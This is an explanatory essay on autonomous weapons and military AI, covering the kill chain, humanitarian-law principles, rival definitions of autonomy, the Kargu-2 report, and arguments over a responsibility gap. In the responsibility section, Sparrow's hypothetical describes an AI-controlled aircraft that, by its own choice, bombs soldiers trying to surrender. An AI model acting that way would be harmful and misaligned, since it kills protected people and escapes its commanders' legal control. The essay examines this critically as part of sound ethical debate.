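# Autonomous weapons and AI in command and control: the debate over where the danger lies

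## The steps from detecting a target to attacking it

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Some are old and simple. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts mines as autonomous weapons, along with ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors detect a target. Governments have discussed limits on these weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. Most governments support work towards a treaty, but several military powers, including Russia and the United States, have resisted one.

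Armed forces also use AI before the decision to attack, in software that sorts surveillance images or recommends targets to a commander. Analysts of nuclear strategy worry about AI in or near the systems that leaders would use to learn of a nuclear attack and order a response. People disagree about which of these uses is the most dangerous, and much of the disagreement depends on which part of an attack the software has taken over.

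The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on an unplanned target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Airmen call the sequence the kill chain. The formula goes back to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff. He predicted that it would become possible within decades to find, follow and target anything moving on the Earth's surface, according to *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000). Attacks that planners schedule days ahead go through the same checks more slowly.

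Suppose a surveillance drone behind a front line detects a utility truck on a farm road at dusk. Enemy soldiers have taken over trucks of this kind to move troops, and families fleeing the fighting drive the same model.

### Finding, identifying and following the truck

Before the drone takes off, a commander decides what to look for and where. In the find step, an analyst watches the video, notices the truck and nominates it for a closer look. Image-recognition software can watch the video instead, and can cover far more of it than a room of analysts could. But the analyst then starts from a list of detections, so a vehicle that the software misses may never be noticed. Whoever set the detection threshold has already decided how many misses to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms.

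The fix step establishes what the truck is and exactly where it is. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of vehicle or aircraft it is; and, where possible, what its operators intend, judged for instance by its direction of travel. Software is best suited to recognising the type. A 94 per cent confidence that the image matches a particular model of truck tells the analyst nothing about the passengers. To find out about them, the analyst would want to know where the truck set out from, whether the people who loaded it carried weapons, and whether other trucks on the road had mattresses on their roofs. Software can help collect such clues, but a person still has to judge what they mean together. A high confidence score can easily encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite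 reasons to doubt it.

The next step is tracking, which means keeping the truck continuously in view. If the track breaks, the team must identify the truck again, and may have to find it again first. Software can follow hundreds of vehicles and hand each from one sensor to the next, while a person can follow only a few and gets tired. But software can also make a mistake that is hard to notice. If the truck drives under some trees and a similar truck comes out the other side, the software may transfer the analyst's correct identification of the first truck to the second.

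### The decision to attack

In the step that the Air Force calls "target", staff choose a weapon and the effect they want from it. They estimate the harm to civilians, consult the list of places that forces may not strike, and check the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may fire. Then they obtain approval. The whole step can take longer than any other. The Air Force delegates approval to whichever headquarters or crew has the best picture of the situation, but some sensitive targets need approval from above the joint force commander.

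Software can do a lot of this work, including matching weapons to targets, calculating expected damage and ranking the options. Such software is a decision-support system, which the ICRC defines as a computerised tool whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions. The commander still decides, but now works from a recommendation and probably decides faster. Faster decisions carry risks even without AI. The U.S. Air Force warns that a compressed decision leaves less time for coordination, and that crews may end up using a munition poorly suited to the job, with more risk to civilians and friendly troops. Software could ease that problem by finishing in seconds an estimate that staff would otherwise skip, but the headquarters could instead use the time saved to attack more targets.

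The law also comes in here, through three principles of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war.

*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. A tank qualifies by its nature, while a civilian truck can qualify through its use. In the ICRC's example, a civilian vehicle that soldiers requisition to reach the front is a lawful target for as long as that use lasts. The same vehicle may be a civilian object again an hour later, when it is parked empty outside a farmhouse.

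*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If the truck is full of soldiers on an empty road, there is little or no civilian harm to weigh. If it stops beside a school, it is still a military objective, but the commander must weigh the expected harm to the children against the military advantage of hitting it, and may have to pick a smaller weapon, wait, or let it go.

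*Precautions* are the steps an attacker must take to protect civilians. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and give a warning where circumstances permit. They must also do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This last duty continues after the order to fire, so fulfilling it can depend on whether anyone can still call the weapon back.

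### The attack, and the person in the loop

In the engage step, a commander confirms that the truck is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it. Much of what happens next depends on what the weapon can do by itself.

If the operator marks the truck on a screen and the missile steers itself there, the weapon is semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. The usual terms for weapons that can pick out targets themselves come from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. A weapon with a human in the loop can pick out the truck but fires only on a person's command. A weapon with a human on the loop attacks the truck unless the person watching stops it, and one with a human out of the loop attacks without any human input. "Autonomous weapon", as defined above,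 covers the last two cases, although governments and campaigners draw the boundary in different places.

The three labels describe who is able to act, but not whether that person has a real chance to. An operator with a minute to look at one truck can check the image and ask a colleague. With three seconds and forty trucks, the same operator has very little chance to intervene. From the start, Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was nominally on the loop but supervised it too little to matter. The same doubt applies to a person in the loop who approves every target the system presents.

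An autonomous weapon also changes the order of the steps. It strikes whatever matches its target profile, a stored description of a type of target, such as its shape, heat or radar signature, or speed. The operator activates the weapon before its sensors detect a matching truck, so the weapon finds, identifies and selects the truck after the last human decision. The operator therefore does not choose, and probably does not know, which vehicle the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that commanders must judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which it is active. That may be feasible for a weapon that responds only to the sonar signature of a particular enemy submarine, since merchant ships are unlikely to match it. It is much harder for a weapon that targets utility trucks, because lawful and unlawful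 targets look alike and the status of each can change within the hour.

The ICRC campaigns for a treaty and acknowledges that states disagree about how much existing law requires. Its account of present practice is more reassuring than the truck example. Militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who watches in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC is concerned about the trend towards using autonomous weapons against more kinds of target and in more kinds of place.

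The last step is assessment. Analysts study whatever images they can get and usually produce a first report within an hour or two of receiving them. Fuller reports draw on several sources, and judging the effect on a whole enemy system can take weeks or months. Software can compare images from before and after the strike. When there is no time to wait for images, the Air Force also estimates damage from the weapon's known accuracy and reliability, though generally not for high-priority targets. Such an estimate is based on the assumption that the target was identified correctly. If a family was in the truck, the record will still show one enemy vehicle destroyed, and nobody will correct the commander's understanding of the situation, or the software, until someone examines the wreck.

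### Three places for AI

AI can be used in the weapon, where its output triggers the strike, or in advising a commander, where its output goes to a person who decides whether to strike. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* notes that the same target-recognition program can control a weapon or feed a decision-support system. A drone that uses AI only to fly and navigate is not an autonomous weapon.

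The third place is nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems through which leaders would learn of a nuclear attack, decide what to do and give orders to nuclear forces. Analysts treat it separately, and the reason is easier to see if the vehicle on the farm road is instead a mobile launcher carrying a nuclear missile.

States put missiles on mobile launchers and submarines because these are hard to find. If an enemy cannot find a state's weapons, that state can still retaliate after a nuclear attack, an ability called second-strike capability. As long as both sides have it, neither gains much by striking first. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. War is still possible under this condition, but the roundtable article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*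 says it should come only if someone deliberately chooses it.

Tracking mobile nuclear launchers is dangerous even before anyone fires. If a country comes to believe that the other side's drones and software can follow all its launchers, it may fear losing them in a surprise attack and feel pressure to use them while it can. This pressure can arise even if analysts carefully check every image. The same article describes a similar risk at sea, where sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect passing missile submarines.

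AI can also affect nuclear decisions through the information that reaches the people making them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired American general Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but he thought its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain". His example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme from 2017 that uses the kind of image recognition that might have found the truck. Its results can end up in the intelligence that shapes a nuclear decision, and the leaders making the decision may not know it. So the three places have distinct roles, but information passes between them.

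### How two debates grew apart

*Losing Humanity* (November 2012) described fully autonomous weapons as not yet existing but possibly arriving within 20 to 30 years, and called for banning them in advance. Within days, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, the first such policy from any country. Critics disagreed about what it meant. Human Rights Watch (2013) read it as requiring a human in the loop for the time being, while the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, in *The rational approach to the inhumanity of automating death by machines*, read it as permission to develop the weapons.

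The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in April 2013. That November, as Human Rights Watch recounted in *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following May under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. The talks have stayed there since, but the campaign's premise has changed. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), an Amnesty International official described the weapons as "no longer a hypothetical future threat". Nine days later, the CCW's parties settled for two more years of work on a possible accord, with no commitment to binding rules, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

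The nuclear discussion took shape around 2018, when the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a paper on AI and the risk of nuclear war. The participants, mostly scholars of deterrence and arms control, asked about early warning, hidden submarines and the pressure to strike first, while campaigners were asking about civilians, accountability and the morality of letting a machine kill. The nuclear analysts also looked to a different kind of diplomacy, between the nuclear powers. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a non-binding agreement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

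For a long time, nobody focused on AI that advises commanders in conventional war. Stewart and Hinds, two advisers at the ICRC, observed in *Algorithms of war* (2023) that autonomous weapons had dominated discussion, while AI that supports human decisions had received less attention. Diplomats have also kept the subjects apart. Sixty countries have endorsed an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. According to Shanahan, its original draft asked governments to maintain human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

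## What counts as an autonomous weapon

Anyone who wants to ban autonomous weapons, or buy them under rules, must first define them. The most common definitions are those of the ICRC, the US Department of Defense and, since September 2026, the CCW's group of governmental experts. All three classify most weapons the same way, but they differ on landmines, drones that can work in more than one mode, and how precisely a person must specify a target to count as having selected it.

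### The three definitions

The ICRC describes autonomous weapons as systems that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention", according to its latest paper, as quoted in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026). This is the broadest of the three definitions. It makes no exception for old or defensive weapons, sets no minimum for software sophistication, and does not require that the weapon kill anyone.

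The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, uses nearly the same words, defining an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that "human" had been dropped. The change makes no practical difference, because the directive defines an operator as a person. A weapon with a human on the loop still counts as autonomous. The directive also covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack. It does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator guides manually.

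The Pentagon's main boundary is in its separate definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which should engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. If an operator launches a weapon against any tank of a given model, the operator has not selected a target in the Pentagon's terms, so the weapon is autonomous.

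The CCW group worked through several drafts of what it calls a characterisation. In December 2025, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) described a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. On 4 September 2026, hours before the group adopted its final report, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how members understood the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, the words "is capable of" applied to the whole paragraph, so the test is what a weapon can do, whatever its designers built it for. The group had considered using a weapon's purpose or primary function as the test but did not adopt that approach.

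The result is not binding, and states were still changing the report on the last night. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported a complaint by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots that delegations had diluted three years of work in the final hours, apparently including the definition. In den Bosch's account is therefore good evidence of how the negotiating group understood the paragraph, but not a substitute for its exact words.

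States also disputed the word "lethal", because the group's mandate concerns *lethal* autonomous weapons systems. Israel and Greece wanted the definition to refer to attacks "with lethal force". Belgium objected that this could exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal ones, and Denmark pointed out that the law on means and methods of warfare has no criterion of lethality. The exchange is in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the talks on 1 September. The December draft had included weapons even when they are used only to damage objects or cause injury. In den Bosch's closing account seems to keep that breadth, since he said any system with the capability counts when someone uses it.

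### What it means to select a target

All of these definitions rely on the verb "select", but Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, finds no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. In the utility truck example, a commander launches a drone over a stretch of road to strike trucks of the model that enemy soldiers have been using, and forty minutes later it strikes one. The commander chose the kind of target, and the drone picked out this particular truck. If the commander and the drone selected it together, then probably no existing weapon selects its targets entirely by itself. If only the drone's part counts as selecting, then even some naval guns from 1980 select their own targets.

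A much more demanding definition of "autonomous" requires a machine to decide what kinds of things are targets, for example that buses are now worth attacking as well as trucks. Sari reports a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons only apply target profiles that people have supplied. British military doctrine in the 2010s nonetheless reserved the word for systems able to understand a commander's higher-level intent. A government that uses such a definition can promise never to build autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon it already has.

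All three definitions avoid this problem because they don't count describing a category of targets as selecting a target. A weapon that searches within the category is therefore autonomous. The December draft explicitly included such a weapon even if a person "sets the parameters of the target(s)". In den Bosch contrasted such a category with a group that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation.

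The edges of such a group are less clear. Norway suggested during the talks that one enemy vehicle with a known licence plate would be a specific target, and a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road would be a specific group. But if the operator names enemy combatants A, B and C, who are in different parts of the battlefield, Norway understood the weapon to be autonomous. The Pentagon's wording suggests the opposite, because the operator has selected each of the three as an individual target, and a semi-autonomous weapon is allowed to identify them. A drone that hunted three named people by face recognition could then count as semi-autonomous, which seems strange, since the drone would still decide that the face in front of it belonged to A.

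Sari thinks drafters have put too much weight on the verbs and the conjunctions that join them. For example, a bill before the US Congress covers weapons that can identify, select "or" engage targets without further intervention, so any one of the three would be enough. Read literally, that could include a missile that only steers itself to a target a pilot has chosen. Sari would instead look at how the operator and the system divide the work. This is probably the best way to understand a particular weapon, though a treaty would still have to specify which divisions of work it forbids.

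The meaning of "select" also affects when attackers must verify the target. The ICRC would have the operator finish verifying before activating the weapon. Sari disagrees, arguing that the duty to verify concerns the actual object under attack, which nobody can identify until the weapon has found it. If he is right, some verification must happen after launch, when the operator may no longer be able to see anything.

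### Autonomy, automation and remote control

None of the three definitions requires artificial intelligence. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles and aircraft, entered service in 1980. Sari notes that it searches for, detects, evaluates and tracks threats, fires at them, and checks whether it has hit them, all without operator input during the engagement. A system like this can work from fixed criteria such as speed and course.

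Machine learning, in which software works out its own rules from examples, greatly widens the range of things that a commander could send an autonomous weapon to attack. Engineers can describe an incoming missile with a few numbers, but they cannot describe a truck or a soldier that way, whereas software trained on images can recognise both. Machine learning also makes errors harder to foresee, because no engineer wrote the rule that the software is applying. These are good reasons to worry more about weapons that use it, but a weapon without it can be just as autonomous. There is also a practical reason to leave the technology out of the definition. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records In den Bosch telling a later meeting that the group had sought a characterisation that would withstand the test of time.

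Engineers often call a machine automated if it follows fixed rules, and autonomous if it can cope with situations its designers did not foresee. The definitions of autonomous weapons ignore this distinction. Sari, for example, introduces the Phalanx as an automated weapon in an article about autonomous weapons. So a manufacturer can describe a product as "merely automated" whether or not a person picks its targets.

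Remote control is different from autonomy. A pilot who flies an armed drone from another continent and fires its missile is in the loop, while a gun on a warship can be autonomous even with sailors standing next to it. News reports use "AI drone" for many kinds of machines, including ones that only navigate by themselves, so it is hard to tell from a headline what a weapon actually did.

### Mines, guns and drones

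A pressure mine explodes under whoever steps on it, possibly years after soldiers laid it. Nobody chooses the victim, and the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's definition might well cover them if the directive did not exclude them by name. Under the CCW wording, whether a mine counts probably depends on the verb "identify", which neither of the other definitions contains. A mine that responds to weight does not identify anything, but a naval mine that responds to the sound of one class of ship arguably does. China told the group that passively activated weapons had existed since the First World War, and that it did not want the definition to include many weapons it considered non-autonomous.

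The ship's gun is the easiest case because a Phalanx falls within all three definitions once a sailor has switched it to automatic. The CCW group counts it even though it is defensive and normally hits missiles rather than people. The Pentagon exempts supervised guns of this kind from its special approval process but still classes them as autonomous.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on what its crew knows at launch. Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition that detects the signal of an enemy radar and dives onto the transmitter, which it can do without machine learning. If the crew launches it against any air-defence radar in a district, it is autonomous under all three definitions. If the crew already knows of one radar and sends the Harpy where its seeker is unlikely to pick up any other, the Pentagon could treat it as semi-autonomous. Its directive allows this for homing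 munitions whose crews rely on tactics and procedures to keep other targets out of the seeker's view.

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot near the end of the flight. Developers have responded with software that locks onto a vehicle the pilot has marked on the screen and steers the drone into it after the link is lost. The Pentagon calls this terminal guidance and classifies a weapon that does only this as semi-autonomous. Such a weapon is not autonomous under the other two definitions either, because a person chose the vehicle.

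It would be different if the drone lost both the link and the vehicle and then looked for another vehicle. The US Department of Defense addressed this case in the 2012 version of the directive, which required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not, after losing communications, attack targets that no authorised operator had selected beforehand.

Some delegations in Geneva wanted a person to determine the circumstances of the engagement as well as choose the target. The United States and Japan preferred to speak of the timing of the attack. Responding to an earlier version of the idea, Israel said that people have already made the critical judgement once they have determined the specific target. Singapore objected that commanders can anticipate the circumstances of an attack, but an enemy or a change in the weather can always alter them. The requirement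 would add little for a drone that flies its last few hundred metres on its own. It would matter more for a munition that takes an hour to reach a marked truck, because by then the truck may be carrying a family instead of soldiers.

Drones with more than one mode are the hardest to classify. Suppose a drone can hunt for vehicles by itself but is now steering towards a tank that its pilot marked. The Pentagon requires the approvals for autonomous weapons if the drone has both modes. The ICRC's definition describes what a weapon does, so on a natural reading the classification would depend on the mode in use. The CCW text seems to both include and exclude this drone. Its general test is capability, which the drone has, but it also excludes a system when the attackers have determined the specific target themselves. Presumably states would argue about this if the definition became part of a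 treaty.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous case involves the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter with an explosive charge, made by the Turkish company STM, that may have more than one operating mode. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo there, described how forces allied to the Tripoli government had pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops the previous year. The panel wrote that armed drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the convoys, and that these weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

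The panel did not claim that this was the first time an autonomous weapon had killed someone, though many newspapers interpreted it that way. It described no specific strike in which a Kargu-2 had found its own target, and it named nobody killed by one. It also mentioned the Kargu-2 in the same sentence as other drones and loitering munitions, so readers cannot tell which weapon hit which vehicle. STM's chief executive later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had a commercial interest in saying so, though the company had also had one in promoting the drone's autonomous features before the controversy.

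Attacking without a data link does not prove autonomy either, since an operator could have marked a vehicle before the link dropped. The panel's summary phrase, "fire, forget and find", does suggest autonomy, because a weapon that already has its target would not need to find one. The report is reasonable evidence that fighters in Libya used a weapon the panel believed could attack by itself, but it does not establish that the weapon did so.

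The table applies the three definitions to each case. The ICRC itself includes mines and ships' guns, and the Pentagon itself excludes mines, but most of the other verdicts are inferences from the definitions' wording.

| Case | ICRC | Directive 3000.09 | CCW expert group, on the chair's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Autonomous | Outside the directive | Unclear; probably not, if it only responds to weight |
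| Ship's defensive gun on automatic | Autonomous | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous |
| Harpy searching an area for any enemy radar | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Autonomous if it found its own targets, which nobody has shown | Autonomous if it had a mode for doing so | Autonomous if it was capable of doing so, unless the attackers chose the specific target |
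| Drone steering to a vehicle its pilot marked, after losing the link | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous; disputable if it can also hunt by itself |
| Drone that loses the link and looks for a new target | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

### Battlefield use in 2025 and 2026

Reports from the past two years have much the same gap as the Libya report. In March 2026 bdnews24 (2026) reported mounting concern over AI-assisted "semi-autonomous" weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf. Six months later Reuters described growing alarm over the use of "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, without naming a weapon or a strike. The two lists of wars overlap heavily, and the reports may differ more in their wording than in the weapons they describe. If "semi-autonomous" is accurate, none of the weapons in the bdnews24 report meets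 the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

In September 2026 Human Rights Watch cited growing reports that armed forces were already deploying autonomous weapons on the battlefield. By November, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, activists were saying that drones able to strike independently had appeared in select instances in some conflict zones, but had not been rolled out widely. Their statement that there had been no wide rollout deserves some weight, because people campaigning for an urgent ban have little reason to understate how far the weapons have spread.

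The public usually learns about specific weapons from the companies that sell them or the armies that face them. The Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its Scout drone had carried out attacks without human oversight on a small scale, but this is a manufacturer's claim about its own product. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an analysis of a Russian drone, the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets by itself. An agency that has the hardware can learn a lot about what a drone can do, but Ukraine also has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Outsiders can't check what happened in a particular attack from either account.

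The older use of autonomous weapons, against missiles and aircraft, is not in doubt. Sari counts more than twenty other states that have adopted the Phalanx. The uncertainty is about the use of weapons that select vehicles or people on their own.

The evidence needed to identify an autonomous weapon depends partly on the definition. If capability is the test, as the CCW group decided, a captured drone with its software intact could show that an army has autonomous weapons. To show that a drone selected its own target, investigators would need to know whether a person had marked the target before the drone hit it. An attack on a target chosen by a person can look identical to one on a target chosen by the drone, both from the ground and in a video of the explosion. Any records that could distinguish them belong to the army that launched the drone.

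## Responsibility and dignity: the moral arguments for a ban

Many people who want to ban autonomous weapons think it matters morally whether a person or a machine chose the target, even when the two attacks look the same. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, the South African human rights lawyer Christof Heyns (2017) separated the question of whether machines can pick targets as lawfully as soldiers do from the question of whether they should have the power of life and death over people even if they can. Heyns thought they should not, even if fully autonomous weapons someday target better than people and could save many lives.

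Philosophers have defended a ban on autonomous weapons with three main arguments. The first is that if a machine chooses the victims, nobody may be responsible for their deaths. The second is that it may be degrading to die by the decision of something that cannot understand what a life is worth. The third is that killing may be right only if the killer acts for the right reasons, which a machine cannot do. Anyone making these arguments has to explain how autonomous weapons differ from the shells, missiles and mines that armies already use to kill people they never see.

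### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The AI does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that killing them would frighten other troops, and not because it has malfunctioned or misidentified them. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow could find nobody to put on trial for the aircraft's attack.

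His argument has six steps, in a version close to the one that Skerker, Purves and Jenkins set out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*:

1. Killing in war is just only if someone is fairly answerable for the deaths.
2. The programmers of an autonomous weapon are not fairly answerable for the deaths it causes.
3. The commander who sends it out is not fairly answerable for them either.
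4. Nor is the machine.
5. There is no other plausible candidate.
6. Therefore it is wrong to fight with autonomous weapons.

Sparrow based the first premise on respect for the enemy. Relatives are entitled to know who killed their family members and why, and an army that cannot tell them is treating its enemies "like vermin". The premise also has a practical basis, since courts cannot deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute. Sparrow accepted that nobody is to blame for some accidental deaths in war. His condition rules out a weapon only if it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes, and he thought anti-personnel mines failed that condition.

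Skerker and colleagues report an objection that two of them had made earlier. If a weapon never made a mistake, it is hard to see why it would matter that nobody would be answerable for one. Sparrow could reply that his premise also covers lawful killings, but the officer who launched the weapon can usually give the relatives an answer for those. The premise therefore matters most for weapons that sometimes kill the wrong people, as all real weapons presumably do.

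Sparrow gave two reasons for excusing the programmers. First, if they warned the army about the weapon's limits and the army used it anyway, the responsibility passes to the army. Second, a weapon that learns from experience may do things that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compared them to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. He made an exception for negligence, such as a company skipping its tests.

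Sparrow's comparison with parents shows that he had in mind machines that form their own beliefs, act on something like desires, and to some extent choose their own ends. He said that weapons that merely find their way to a target without supervision raised no new ethical question. His argument therefore does not apply to the Phalanx, and probably not to a drone that searches a road for one model of truck, although both are autonomous weapons by the usual definitions. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and argues that the machine Sparrow describes is incoherent, because it makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. Sparrow's best answer is his example of child soldiers, who make real decisions even though we do not hold them fully responsible.

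### The commander's responsibility

Most of the dispute is about whether the commander can fairly be held responsible. Artillery officers know that some shells will land in the wrong place, and we hold them responsible for deciding to fire. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon also knowingly takes a risk, so it seems natural to treat them the same way. Sparrow accepted this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he thought it was unfair if the weapon truly chose its own targets, because the officer would then be punished for a choice that someone or something else made.

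*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) turns the example of child soldiers against Robert Sparrow. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in and around Uganda. Kony and his lieutenants were clearly responsible for the people those children killed, because they gave weapons to people without the judgement to use them. Similarly, someone who sends a learner driver out alone in a car is responsible for the crash. Simpson and Müller conclude that a machine's near-autonomy does not excuse the people who deploy it.

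In most cases this reply works. An officer who sends a truck-hunting drone over a road full of refugees is responsible for launching it there, even though the drone picked the truck. Moral responsibility may not lead to a conviction, since war crimes usually require more than carelessness. The difficult case is an officer who read the test reports, kept the weapon within its limits and had every reason to trust it, but whose weapon then bombed people who were surrendering. Blaming that officer does seem unfair.

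Simpson and Müller do not suggest blaming the machine instead. Sparrow considered docking its wages or destroying it, but thought this would count as punishment only if the machine could suffer in a way that aroused our sympathy. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the claim that machines are not fit subjects for punishment, but even if that is right, putting the weapon on trial would not excuse the people who sent it.

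Other writers argue that Sparrow overlooked some candidates for responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, divides responsibility among the people in the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing agree beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of the office. Victims' relatives would then at least know who was answerable. The person might become a scapegoat for events beyond their control, although having volunteered makes that less unfair. They would also have a strong incentive to ask about the weapon's failures before signing.

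Dividing responsibility also has a drawback. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) points out that errors in war are likely to come from linked mistakes by people and machines, and proposes accountability for the system as a whole. Under that approach, many people could each be found slightly responsible without any of them losing a job. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the Blog of the APA, sees an advantage in spreading responsibility, because young soldiers now carry much of the moral burden of their countries' wars. Spreading it would benefit those soldiers, but it would not help a family trying to find out why a missile hit their house.

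*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology. This seems right about today's weapons. Before a launch, an army can decide who authorises it, what the weapon records and who investigates afterwards. If the army does none of this, critics have good grounds to object to its use of the weapon, but weaker grounds to call for a ban everywhere.

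### A tolerable failure rate

Simpson and Müller address the remaining case, the officer who did everything properly, by looking at how societies treat other dangerous products. If a seven-ton truck drives onto a bridge with a five-ton limit and the bridge collapses, the driver is to blame. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge falls in a once-in-300-years flood, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make it withstand such a flood could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the reliability a product ought to have its "tolerance level".

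With some products, one failure cannot show whether anyone did wrong. Suppose regulators accept that a malaria drug will make one patient in a thousand hallucinate. One hallucinating patient cannot show whether the drug meets that standard, because that depends on its record across many patients. The manufacturer may owe that patient compensation without being to blame for selling the drug.

A weapon could have a standard of this kind too, such as at most one attack on a civilian for every hundred on combatants. Governments would set the standard and license weapons that met it, manufacturers would build to it, and commanders would stay within the licensed conditions. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths, but if everyone did their part and the weapon still killed a farmer, nobody would be to blame. Simpson and Müller admit this gap in blame and argue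 that it is sometimes acceptable. The state could still explain what happened and compensate the farmer's family.

Sparrow would presumably call this giving up. The farmer agreed to nothing and does not benefit from the weapon, while the army that uses it keeps its own soldiers safe. Simpson and Müller test this objection with a comparison of policies, partly borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman. In it, twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, which a government can reduce in different ways.

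| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Shift risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| Protect half completely | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk leads to fewer deaths than halving it for everyone, but it raises one million people's risk fivefold for the benefit of others. Protecting half the population completely is also unequal, yet everyone is safer than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can be like this last policy, with the attacker's soldiers facing no risk and the civilians on the other side facing less than they would from an all-human force. They therefore argue for regulating the weapons rather than banning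 them, on the conditions that the risk to civilians is lower than it would be with human soldiers and as low as the technology allows.

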